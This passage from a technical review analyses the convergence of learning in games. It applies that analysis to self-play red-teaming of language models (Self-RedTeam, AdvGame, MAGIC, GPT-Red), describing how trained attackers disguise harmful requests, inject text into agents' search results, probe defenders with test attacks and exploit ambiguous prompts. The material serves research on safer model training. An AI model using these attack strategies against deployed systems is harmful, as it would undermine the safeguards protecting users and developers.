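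Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, the divergence from the QRE shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + ητ at every step. In the guarding game, where L is 3, the largest permitted step size halves this bound on the divergence about every 7 steps at τ = 1 and about every 620 steps at τ = 0.1. The penalty is essential, since with τ = 0 the version of the method that uses Euclidean distance is known to cycle or diverge at any step size.

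For games with several steps, the proof uses the sequence form, which describes a strategy by the probability that the player's own choices follow each sequence of moves. In the two-step game, the attacker's sequences are "1", "2", "2 then 1" and "2 then 2". The probabilities of the first two add up to 1, and those of the last two add up to the probability of "2". The number of sequences grows with the number of information sets, not plans, and expected payoffs are still linear in the sequence probabilities. The method adds up the entropy of every decision, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead to that decision. This is equivalent to smoothing over whole plans, so the players converge to the normal-form QRE at the same kind of exponential rate.

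Players can also apply the update separately at each information set, which is easier to combine with ordinary reinforcement learning. If this version converges, it reaches an agent QRE. It converged in all four small games that Sokota and colleagues tried, including Leduc poker, but they have no proof that it always does.

The proof applies to the last iterate, but it assumes each player knows the exact expected payoff of every option against the opponent's current strategy, not just the opponent's past moves.

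### Regularised Nash dynamics

Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet stops at a QRE, so some exploitability always remains. A player can try to get closer to a Nash equilibrium by lowering the temperature or moving the magnet during training. Both methods worked in Sokota and colleagues' experiments, but *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has proved convergence for either.

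Regularised Nash dynamics, which Julien Perolat and colleagues used to train a Stratego player, changes the payoffs instead. A penalty for departing from a reference strategy is subtracted from each player's payoff and added to its opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum. Once the players' strategies converge in the modified game, those strategies become the new references and the process repeats.

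For example, suppose players in the one-step guarding game start from uniform references and keep τ = 1. They first reach the usual QRE, where the defender guards 1 with probability 0.69. Successive resets then move this probability to 0.73, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66, spiraling toward the Nash equilibrium at 0.67 even though the temperature never falls. The first reset raises the defender's worst-case loss from 0.38 to 0.47, so stopping early can leave the defender worse off than at the QRE.

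According to Sokota and colleagues, an earlier paper by Perolat's group proves exponential convergence to the regularised equilibrium in games with several steps, but only in continuous time. Neither that proof nor their own covers the case closest to practical reinforcement learning, in which players update each decision in discrete steps, using the expected payoffs of its actions.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

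Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and limit the size of each update. Researchers had long thought them unsuitable for games with hidden moves because naive self-play can cycle. In Sokota and colleagues' experiments, magnetic mirror descent reliably became harder to exploit with more training, but PPO did not.

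In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier researchers had tuned PPO badly. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability, which they define as half the Nash gap, for five fairly large games. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

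They compared seven algorithms:

- three generic policy-gradient methods, namely PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent
- neural fictitious self-play
- regularised Nash dynamics
- PSRO, which trains best responses to mixtures of earlier strategies
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker-like games by keeping regret low at each information set

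For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. The total was 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

The three generic methods did best, and about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO had only sporadic success, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The ranking was the same when the trained players played each other.

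The amount of smoothing mattered a great deal. On average, the generic methods were hardest to exploit when the weight on the entropy bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. The library that Sokota and colleagues used for PPO has a default of 0, so their PPO players probably had no entropy bonus at all. (These weights are not temperatures in units of payoff, because PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action is.)

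Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, without neural networks. They tested both on the version of tic-tac-toe in which a player who chooses an occupied square loses the turn. After 512 iterations, exploitability was 0.29 for fictitious play and 0.016 for counterfactual regret minimisation. Fictitious play therefore converges slowly here even when every best response is exact.

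The comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar, the study tested only one version of each specialised method, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. It also measures performance and does not prove convergence. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) provides the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method in such games. It shows that at least one strategy pair produced during training comes close to a regularised equilibrium. This is weaker than convergence of the last iterate, since a developer would still have to identify that pair.

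### Games with a changing state

In a stochastic game, the players' moves affect a state, such as which machines in a network an attacker controls, and the state affects later payoffs. Play can go on forever, with later payoffs counting for less, so a player has infinitely many plans and the matrix theorem no longer applies. Players can still use stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. But the matrix proof requires a player's payoff to be linear in its strategy, and here it is not, because the strategy also changes how often the game visits each state.

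Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, solve this by having each player keep two records for every state s. One is the usual tally of moves in that state. The other, u(s), is an estimate of what the player can expect from s onwards. Together they define a one-step game in which the payoff of a pair of moves a is

(1 − δ) r(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

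where r is the immediate payoff, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and δ is the weight on the future. The player chooses a smoothed best response in this game, and then updates both records.

In zero-sum games, Baudin and Laraki prove that the frequencies of play converge with probability one to within a margin of a regularised equilibrium, though they don't give a rate of convergence. The margin is proportional to β, a constant that sets how quickly the players update u, so slower updates give a smaller margin. The players must start with the same estimates, and the game must keep returning to every state whatever they do. They don't need to know P or r in advance, because they can estimate both from experience, even if their payoffs are noisy.

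However, each player must see the current state and the opponent's past actions. Baudin and Laraki list the case without past actions as a challenging open problem. The payoff-only algorithm that Chen and colleagues published the next year partly solves it, but its players still see the state. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2022) proves convergence for games in which a single player controls the transitions out of each state. The payoffs can be zero-sum in some states and identical in others, but players again see the state and each other's actions.

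### An intrusion the defender cannot see

A defender on a real network often doesn't know the state, because it can't tell whether an attack is under way. In Hammar and Stadler (2020), *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, an attacker and a defender learned by policy gradient on a small simulated network. They found some effective strategies, but the paper offers no convergence guarantee and describes convergence as a remaining challenge.

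Hammar and Stadler's later paper, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), uses a simpler game with more structure. The attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion. The defender has seven actions, which it must take in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to cutting off all outside access. It gains points for acting during an intrusion, and loses points for acting when there is none and for as long as an intrusion continues. It sees only the alerts from its detection system, while the attacker sees everything, including those alerts.

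The defender combines the alerts into a belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. If b is 0.1 and the latest alert level is four times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise, Bayes' rule raises b to 0.31. (The full calculation also allows for the chance that the attacker has just started or stopped.)

Hammar and Stadler prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. They also prove that, if higher alert levels are stronger evidence of an intrusion, the defender always has a best response that acts whenever b reaches a threshold. This threshold never falls as the defender uses up its actions, so the defender saves its last and most disruptive action for when it is most confident. If the defender's probability of acting never falls as b rises, the attacker has a similar best response, with thresholds on the probability that the defender is about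 to act. Seven thresholds therefore describe the defender's best response, and fourteen describe the attacker's.

Threshold fictitious self-play searches only over these thresholds. In each iteration, each player nudges its thresholds up and down at random in simulated episodes and moves them in the direction that does better. The player then adds the result to its past best responses, and its new strategy is a mixture of all of them.

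Hammar and Stadler estimate the distance from equilibrium by training a new best response against each side and adding up the two gains. The sum would equal the Nash gap if the best responses were exact. A learned best response may miss some weaknesses, so the sum can understate the distance.

The alert distributions were estimated from 23,000 time steps on an emulated network of 31 devices, and training then ran in a simulator with four random seeds. The estimated gap fell to a small value and levelled off after about 100 iterations, much sooner than with neural fictitious self-play. On the emulated network, intrusions lasted an average of two 30-second steps against the learned defender and three against a defender that followed the recommendations of Snort, a widely used detection system. A defender that acted on every alert almost eliminated intrusions, but only because it usually used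 up all its actions, including the one that blocks every client, before an intrusion began.

These results show that fictitious play can work well when the defender cannot see the state. But very little is hidden from either side during training. The simulator gives each side the other's current strategy to train against, and the defender needs the attacker's strategy to update its belief correctly. If a real attacker used a different strategy, the same alerts could lead the defender to the wrong belief.

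## What do attacker and defender models see of each other in training?

In the intrusion game, the defender saw only alerts. A language-model defender usually sees the attack itself, because it reads the attacker's whole prompt before answering, but it isn't given the attacker's goal. The attacker's view varies more between systems. Some attackers get no information about the defender except a score, while OpenAI's GPT-Red can test attacks on the defender before committing to one.

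### Four training systems

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. Meta's AdvGame, described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), gives each role its own model. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the roles. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker against many defenders.

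| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker, often partway through the defender's task |
| What the attacker starts with | A seed request, and whether it is harmful | A seed request, and whether it is harmful | A seed request | A goal, and usually the latest user message and the text it may replace |
| What it sees of the defender before its final move | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or earlier replies in multi-turn play | Results of a limited number of test attacks, sometimes with the full trajectory and token probabilities |
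| What it learns afterwards | A score | Which of its two prompts did better | A score | A score |
| What the defender sees | The prompt | The prompt | The prompt | Its task and the attacker's text |
| What the defender doesn't know | The seed | The seed | The seed | The attacker's goal |

A round of Self-RedTeam starts with a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to get a harmful answer, and rewrites a benign one to look suspicious so that the defender wrongly refuses it. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender instead. The defender answers under a neutral instruction that doesn't mention an attacker, so it isn't told whether it has an opponent. A judge labels the exchange, and both roles learn from the labels.

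In AdvGame, the attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and the defender writes two answers to each prompt. A judge picks the better answer to each prompt and then compares the two prompts by those answers. The attacker therefore trains against a defender slightly better than the current one. MAGIC trains the two sides in turns, freezing the attacker while the defender learns and then the reverse.

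In GPT-Red, the defender is typically an agent in the middle of a task, such as searching the web. The training system picks a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result. The attacker can then test drafts of its attack on the defender. Once the attacker submits a final version, the system discards the test runs, checks that the attack obeys the rules, inserts it and lets the defender continue. Both sides learn from the outcome.

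### Seeing the attack before answering

In the guarding game, the defender commits to a guard before it knows the attack. If it could see the attack first, it would always choose the matching guard, the attacker would lose a point every round, and neither side would gain anything by mixing. Language-model defenders see the attack before they respond, so unpredictability matters less to them than in the guarding game.

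However, the defender's strategy is now a rule for answering every possible prompt. With two attacks and two guards, there are four such rules. With 1,000 prompts and two possible answers to each, there are about 10³⁰¹. The convergence theorem requires the attacker to see the defender's whole plan, but as in other games with several steps, even an attacker that read every reply would not see all of it.

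Wen and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues' safety theorem guarantees safety only on average, and they use the order of moves to strengthen it. At a Nash equilibrium, a defender could still answer some prompt unsafely one time in ten, as long as the attacker did better with a different prompt. Wen and colleagues instead require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe answer is always available, the defender then never gives an unsafe one. They say that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models. Their proof also assumes that the defender's payoff depends only on the prompt and the answer, although in the system they train it also depends on the seed.

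### The hidden seed

A defender that can't see the seed has imperfect information. This makes its problem harder only if the right answer depends on the seed as well as on the prompt.

In Self-RedTeam, the defender sees the attacker's rewritten prompt but not the seed it came from. The defender may misjudge the rewritten prompt, but seeing the seed would not change which answer scores best, because the judge uses the rewritten prompt to assess whether a refusal was right. The seed matters only for a separate reward, which the attacker earns by keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign.

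In MAGIC, the seed determines whether a refusal gains or loses points. In AdvGame, it determines whether the judge prefers the more helpful answer or the better deflection (a reply that offers safe, related information). An attacker could exploit this by turning both kinds of seed into the same ambiguous prompt.

Suppose the defender gains 1 point for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses 1 point otherwise. Harmful and benign seeds are equally common, and the attacker uses the same ambiguous prompt for 30% of harmful seeds and 10% of benign ones. The prompt then comes from a harmful seed three times out of four, so the defender should refuse, which earns it 0.5 on average. If the attacker swapped the two percentages, the defender should answer instead. A defender with access to the seed would earn 1 with either set of percentages. Without the seed, its best response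 depends on the attacker's strategy.

AdvGame limits this problem with a judge that rejects prompts whose meaning differs from the seed's. The judge might still accept an ambiguous prompt for both kinds of seed.

The hidden seed also limits a theoretical result about AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium by finding the defender's best strategy separately for each combination of seed and prompt, so the defender's problem doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. They acknowledge that the solution depends on the seed, while the defender they train has to infer the seed from the prompt. For the ambiguous prompt above, the solution is to refuse when the seed is harmful and answer when it is benign, which a defender that sees only the prompt can't do. The uniqueness result therefore applies to a defender that sees the seed, unlike the one they train.

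GPT-Red's defender isn't told the attacker's goal, or whether a given web page or file contains an attack. It can partly avoid this problem by following a fixed rule that instructions from the developer and the user outrank anything in a retrieved document. A defender that never obeys instructions in retrieved text doesn't need to identify who wrote them, but it still has to decide which claims in the text to rely on.

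Showing the defender the seed during training would be a mistake, because the seed labels the request as harmful or benign and users' requests come with no such label. A defender that had learned to rely on the label would perform poorly without it.

### Hidden reasoning

Self-RedTeam hides each role's chain of thought from the opponent and leaves it out of the game score, so the reasoning works like a private coin toss that the opponent doesn't need to see. MAGIC hides the attacker's reasoning in the same way. It doesn't require the defender to reason in a set format, because that requirement reduced the defender's general ability.

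The full training objective in Self-RedTeam partly depends on the reasoning. It rewards both roles for keeping their reasoning and answer in the correct format, and penalises them for drifting from the original model, counting every token they write. Terms like these could in principle distort the choice of prompts. Softmax over whole plans favours moves that appear in many plans, and an entropy bonus on complete outputs would likewise favour prompts that many different chains of thought lead to.

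The drift penalty avoids this distortion, as a short calculation shows. Let π₀ be the original model, β the weight of the penalty and r(y) the average score of prompt y against a fixed defender. The best probability for reasoning z followed by prompt y is then proportional to

π₀(z, y) exp(r(y)/β)

Adding this up over all possible reasoning gives

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model ends up at prompt y by any route. The number of routes makes no difference. The format reward doesn't change the result either once the attacker always follows the format, because every output then earns the same amount.

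Keeping the reasoning out of the opponent's input doesn't isolate the two roles if they share a model. In Self-RedTeam, training on the attacker's reasoning changes the same weights that the defender uses. Paulus and colleagues argue that this can entangle the two objectives, and that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues also object that the opposing objectives pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues partly address the conflict by normalising the training signal separately for each role, which they found critical. Using separate models avoids the problem but requires the developer to train both.

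### What the attacker learns about the defender

The attackers in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC get payoff-only feedback, except in MAGIC's multi-turn version. They write a prompt without having seen anything the defender has done, and the defender's reply affects them only through the judge's verdict.

The level of detail in the verdict varies between methods. Self-RedTeam's score combines yes-or-no labels for harm and refusal. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model for both roles, has a judge rate each reply from 1 to 5 and converts the rating into opposite rewards for attacker and defender.

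AdvGame's attacker learns only which of two prompts won. This can be enough for a softmax player, which needs only the differences between payoffs. Paulus and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of winning is a logistic function of the difference in payoff. Under this model, a prompt that beats another 73% of the time has a payoff one point higher. The judge's inconsistency is useful because a judge that always picked the better prompt wouldn't show how much better it was.

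The defender also learns from a score or a comparison, but it has the advantage of seeing the prompt, so it can learn different answers to different prompts. Neither side in any of the four systems keeps the tally of past moves that defines smoothed fictitious play. Earlier rounds influence a model only through changes to its weights.

Learning from scores is easiest when the opponent does not change. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) distinguishes systems that train both sides from earlier ones that trained only an attacker against a fixed defender. In a small game, Chen and colleagues' payoff-only learner can find an approximate best response to a fixed defender.

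GPT-Red's attacker can learn much more. After a test attack, it sometimes sees the defender's full trajectory, often with the log-likelihood of each token, which measures how likely the defender was to write it. These data tell the attacker about the defender's mixed strategy as well as one draw from it. In the guarding game, an attacker that sees only the defender's choices needs about 2,200 of them to estimate q with a standard error of 0.01, while an attacker that sees the probability itself needs only one observation.

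Test attacks don't necessarily put a good defender at a disadvantage. Suppose the attacker in the guarding game could test the defender as often as it liked, with the defender drawing a new guard each time. The attacker would learn q and then play its best response. The defender's best choice would still be q = 2/3, and it would still lose only 1/3 on average. Such an attacker would be an excellent training partner, because the defender's average loss in training would equal its worst-case loss. GPT-Red only partly matches this attacker, since its queries are limited and it doesn't always find the best attack.

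Testing is much more harmful if the defender keeps the same guard for the real attack. This is a risk for a developer who plays the average strategy by picking a saved defender at random for each episode. Suppose two thirds of the saved versions always guard 1 and the rest always guard 2. Without testing, an attacker would earn at most 1/3. If it could test the version it was about to face, it would earn 1 against the first kind and 3 against the second, for an average of 5/3. To keep the protection of the average strategy, the developer would have to draw a new version after every query.

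Wallace and colleagues found signs that an attacker learns to tell defenders apart. They trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponent and adapt.

The defender, for its part, never sees or learns from the test runs, which work like private reasoning.

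### What the developer can see

A developer who trains both sides has both models and every seed, prompt, answer and score. The limits on payoff-only learning apply to players who receive only their payoffs, and the developer can give them more. Payoff-only learners can need millions of rounds even in small games, and Liu and colleagues train on only 26,000 seeds, so a developer working at that scale has good reason to use the extra information.

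The developer can estimate the defender's worst-case loss by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it, much as Hammar and Stadler did, though this usually underestimates the loss. MAGIC already freezes each side in turn, but only for a set number of training steps, so the frozen side may start training again before the other has reached a best response.

The developer can also play saved attackers against saved defenders. Wallace and colleagues do this to track training progress, as do Wen and colleagues, who use 320 harmful requests. That is enough to measure a pairing's success rate with a standard error below three percentage points. With ten saved versions of each side, filling in a ten-by-ten payoff table would take 32,000 exchanges. The developer could then calculate which mix of the ten defenders has the lowest worst-case loss against the ten attackers. A new attacker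 might still do better than any of the ten.

AdvGame instead keeps a moving average of each model's weights, generates its training data with the averaged models and returns them at the end. But averaging two networks' weights doesn't necessarily average their strategies. If one network always guards 1 and the other always guards 2, a network with their average weights need not guard 1 and 2 equally often. A moving average also counts older versions less and less, whereas fictitious play counts all past moves equally. The guarantees for the average iterate therefore don't cover AdvGame's final defender.

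Paulus and colleagues mention a simpler variant that trains each side against the other's current model, and suggest seeing it as a form of fictitious play. The two are only loosely similar, because a player in fictitious play responds to all of the opponent's past play.

Even with full access, a developer can't try every prompt or read the defender's worst-case loss from its weights. The obstacle is the amount of searching required, and showing the players more of each other's moves would not remove it.

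### When moves stay hidden

The developer loses this advantage when separate parties control the two sides. An outside attacker normally can't inspect a company's model or training records, and the company can't inspect the attacker's methods. After deployment, a defender may also face an attacker that sees more or less than the one it trained against.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete information about the model and software behind the real system. In another test, the attacker could query the defender freely enough to refine its attacks, and the defender lacked the system-level protections of a deployed model. Wallace and colleagues say that without these protections, the attacker succeeded more often than a real one would.

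Self-RedTeam has the opposite problem, because its attacker writes a single prompt and never reads the reply, while a real attacker can read it and try again. Liu and colleagues therefore also test their defender against outside attack methods that adapt to its replies. Paulus and colleagues also test against an attack that needs access to the defender's weights, which AdvGame's attacker never has. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access and can query the model without limit.

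The defender's information also gets worse after deployment. During training, a judge scores every exchange, often with access to the seed. A deployed defender still receives the prompt, but it rarely receives any information about whether the user meant harm or whether its answer caused any. If a monitoring tool supplies that information, the defender gets noisy reports through an observation channel, which none of the four systems deliberately builds into training. If it gets no reports at all, it can't improve by experience, like the spam filter without feedback.

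## Does self-play training of language models meet the theorem's other conditions?

Besides requiring that players see each other's moves, Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem requires that the game be zero-sum or equivalent to a zero-sum game, that each player control its own strategy, and that each give smoothed best responses to the other's average past play. No current system for training language models meets all these conditions, but some violations matter less than others.

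### Are the payoffs zero-sum?

The core of Self-RedTeam's score is zero-sum. A judge model labels the attacker's prompt as harmful or benign, and the defender's reply as harmful or harmless and as a refusal or an answer. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses them for the reverse. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's total. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender scores as follows.

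| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The bonuses for correct format and for faithfulness to the seed are not zero-sum, because one side's bonus doesn't reduce the other's reward. The theorem still applies if a player's bonus depends only on that player's own action, as both of the attacker's bonuses do. The defender's format bonus is a borderline case, since a defender might follow the format for some prompts and not others. Once the defender always follows the format, the bonus is constant.

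Liu and colleagues justify the bonuses differently, by treating format and faithfulness as limits on the strategies each side may use. This leaves a zero-sum game with fewer strategies. Nobody can impose such limits exactly on a neural network, so the training uses penalties instead. Heavier penalties bring the trained game closer to the game with fewer strategies. They also acknowledge that their safety theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence".

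Even if the bonuses don't prevent convergence, they affect what the defender learns. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it benign, the attacker loses the faithfulness bonus. If the defender then gives a harmful answer, the attacker scores 0 instead of 2. Self-RedTeam therefore discourages the best-disguised attacks, which real attackers have good reason to use.

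AdvGame deliberately moves further from a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. Suppose the defender scores 1 for deflecting a harmful request and 0 for anything else. An attacker that receives the negative of this score does as well by confusing the defender into writing gibberish as by getting harmful help. The researchers expect it to settle for gibberish, which would teach the defender little about resisting real attacks. They instead reward the attacker for compliance when the seed is harmful and for deflection when it is benign. Gibberish then earns neither side anything, so both do better by avoiding it. A shared interest of this kind stops play from converging in Shapley's game.

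GPT-Red's rewards are typically asymmetric too. Wallace and colleagues check whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed its original task. If the defender resists the attack but fails to complete the task, neither side succeeds.

The shared interest may do less harm here than in Shapley's game, because the defender sees the prompt before it answers. In Self-RedTeam, the best answer to a prompt depends only on the prompt. A defender that learned its answer to each prompt separately would settle on the best answers regardless of how the attacker behaved, as long as every prompt kept coming up. The attacker would then face a fixed opponent and could settle too, whatever its payoffs were. AdvGame has a unique equilibrium by the same reasoning, although there the defender would need to see the seed.

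But a language model does not learn its answer to each prompt separately. Training it to refuse one disguised request also makes it more likely to refuse harmless requests that look similar. The attacker can then switch to the harmless requests, which trains the defender to answer them, and the disguised requests start working again. When the model can't tell two prompts apart, its best answer depends on how often the attacker sends each one, so the zero-sum condition matters again.

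### One model or two?

The theorem assumes that a player can change its own strategy without changing its opponent's. In Self-RedTeam, the same weights produce both strategies.

In an extreme version of this, a single number x is both the probability that the attacker plays type 1 in the guarding game and the probability that the defender guards 1. The equilibrium needs 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so no value of x can reach it. The attacker's payoff rises with its own probability at a rate of 4 − 6x, and the defender's rises with its own at a rate of 6x − 2. If training adds the two rates, x rises at a constant rate of 2 until the attacker always plays type 1 and the defender always guards 1. The defender then wins a point every round in training, but would lose one every round to a new attacker that played type 2.

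A language model has much more freedom than this, because it gets different instructions in each role. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the roles still interfere. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely, so the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle. When an attack succeeds, training reinforces it while also pushing the model to correct the weakness it exploited. They conclude that these two conflicting updates leave the model mediocre in both roles.

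The first half of this argument is weak, since an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail. The second half depends on how the updates overlap. Let V be the defender's average score. Let g_D be the gradient of V through the defender's answers, and g_A its gradient through the attacker's prompts. A training step of size η moves the weights by η(g_D − g_A). To first order, it improves the two roles by

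defence: η(|g_D|² − g_D·g_A)

attack: η(|g_A|² − g_D·g_A)

where each improvement is measured with the other role held fixed. With separate weights, the inner product g_D·g_A would disappear from both lines. If it is positive, changes that improve the answers also weaken the attacks, and both roles learn more slowly than they would alone. If it is negative, sharing helps both. This could happen if learning to write disguised requests also helps a model recognise them.

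The change in V is the defence's improvement minus the attack's, so the inner product cancels. A developer therefore can't tell from the average training score alone whether the roles are interfering. Testing each role against outside opponents would be more informative.

La Malfa and colleagues ran tests of this kind but did not measure the inner product. They froze Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and trained two adapters on each, one for attacking and one for defending. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here 1% to 3% of the model's size. They used the same instructions and judge as Self-RedTeam. Each trained attacker then rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the target had given substantial harmful help.

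| Attack success rate | Self-RedTeam attacker | Attacker with its own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, against the untrained base model | 18% | 35% |
| 7B, against the untrained base model | 9% | 24% |
| 3B, against the other method's defender | 6% | 17% |
| 7B, against the other method's defender | 6% | 18% |

With 100 requests per cell, the gaps are between 2.5 and 3 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The first two rows are better evidence about attackers because both attackers faced the same target. In the last two rows, a weak defender would have the same effect as a strong attacker.

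The separately trained attackers were stronger, but sharing weights may not be the reason. Self-RedTeam trains all of a model's weights, while the new method trains only adapters, and at higher learning rates. La Malfa and colleagues do not report a run in which both roles shared one adapter, which would have helped separate these explanations. Some of the gap at 3B also arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving the prompt instead of an attack. This was much rarer at 7B, where the separately trained attacker's prompts were nearly three times as long and better disguised.

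The results for defenders depend on model size. At 3B, the defender with its own adapter beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. At 14B, Self-RedTeam was ahead on five of the seven, and on one of those five the defender with its own adapter did slightly worse than the untrained model. Perhaps a larger model has enough capacity to keep the roles separate, so sharing would matter less as models grow. Adapter training was also unstable. One 7B run collapsed, and the resulting model failed on at least 80% of the prompts in every test that measured attack success.

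Sharing also has a more practical drawback. Paulus and colleagues found that the standard, safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a copy without its safety training as the attacker. A developer using a single model for both roles can't do this without also removing the defender's safety training.

### Training against the latest opponent

Self-RedTeam trains each role against the opponent's current version. At every step it freezes the weights, generates a batch of exchanges, scores them and adjusts the weights slightly before generating the next batch. Unlike the theorem's update, this one does not use the opponent's history, and it makes only a small move toward a better response instead of a complete smoothed best response.

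In the guarding game, this can drive the players away from equilibrium. Suppose each knows the other's current probability and moves its own in the direction that pays:

p rises by η(4 − 6q)

q rises by η(6p − 2)

Each step multiplies the distance from the Nash equilibrium by √(1 + 36η²), so the strategies spiral outward. With η = 0.01, the distance doubles about every 390 steps.

Smoothing can reverse the spiral if both players receive an entropy bonus. Strategies close to the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) then spiral inward when the temperature is above roughly 4η, so training against the latest opponent can converge if the steps are small enough for the amount of smoothing. The proof for magnetic mirror descent has a similar condition, and its magnet serves the same purpose as the reference model in language-model training. But that proof assumes exact expected payoffs and a separate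 probability for every action. Language-model training estimates payoffs from samples, and each step changes the probabilities of many prompts and answers. Self-RedTeam's runs also stop after 200 steps, whether or not the two roles have converged.

Paulus and colleagues base one version of AdvGame on Nash-MD, a method that trains a model against a blend of its latest version and the reference model. Nash-MD's last-iterate convergence proof applies to strategies stored as tables, in a game between two interchangeable players who each try to write the answer that a judge prefers. The proof doesn't cover AdvGame, which has one such game for the attacker and another for the defender, because each game changes as the other is solved.

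A developer can get closer to fictitious play by keeping old opponents. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, proposed a method of this kind for what they call the Red Teaming Game. Each side starts with one model, and every iteration has three stages:

1. Each side trains a new model by reinforcement learning against the other side's existing models, drawing one at random for each episode.
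2. The new models join their populations, and the attackers play the defenders to fill in a table of payoffs.
3. A solver finds an equilibrium of that table, which determines how often each model appears in the next iteration.

If the old models appeared equally often and each new model were an exact best response, this would be ordinary fictitious play, because drawing uniformly from past strategies amounts to playing their average. The Red Teaming Game instead gives more weight to the models that matter most in the current table.

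Ma and colleagues connect their method to Leslie and Collins's 2006 theorem, which allows imperfect best responses if the errors vanish over time. They also reward new models for being different from old ones, and the theorem requires the weight on this reward to fade to zero. The theorem applies to an average strategy that moves toward each new response in shrinking steps. The version of the method that uses a solver doesn't fit, because solving the table again can change the mixture abruptly. Even with the right averaging, nothing ensures that the errors of reinforcement learning on a language model will vanish.

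GPT-Red trains its attacker against a population of defenders that includes OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Ma and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which 78% of the prompts from an attacker trained against a fixed defender were about stealing or killing. When several defenders have different weaknesses, a single type of attack earns less reward, which favors a wider range of attacks.

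GPT-Red still differs from fictitious play in two ways. A player in fictitious play responds to the average opponent without knowing which past strategy it will meet, but GPT-Red's attacker can use test attacks to work out which defender it faces. GPT-Red also has a population of defenders but only one attacker. The defenders train against that attacker as it changes, so they might lose their resistance to attacks it has stopped using. A population of past attackers would keep exposing the defenders to those attacks.

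### A penalty that pulls toward the starting model

In place of an entropy bonus, language-model training usually has a penalty for diverging from a reference model, most often the model as it was before training. If π₀ is the reference strategy, β is the weight on the penalty and u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, a player chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) u(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

Moving a little probability from one action to another must not improve this total at the best π. That requires u(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) to be the same for every action, which gives

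π(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(u(a)/β)

This is the softmax rule at temperature β, with every action weighted by its probability under the reference model. It is also ordinary softmax with an extra payoff of β ln π₀(a) for action a. When both players respond to each other this way, they are at a QRE anchored to the reference models. In a game with one simultaneous move, the extra payoff depends only on a player's own action, so the theorem still applies. Each β has exactly one anchored QRE, and smoothed fictitious play with this response rule converges to it. Paulus and colleagues derive the same formula for both roles in AdvGame, applied separately to each seed for the attacker and to each prompt for the defender.

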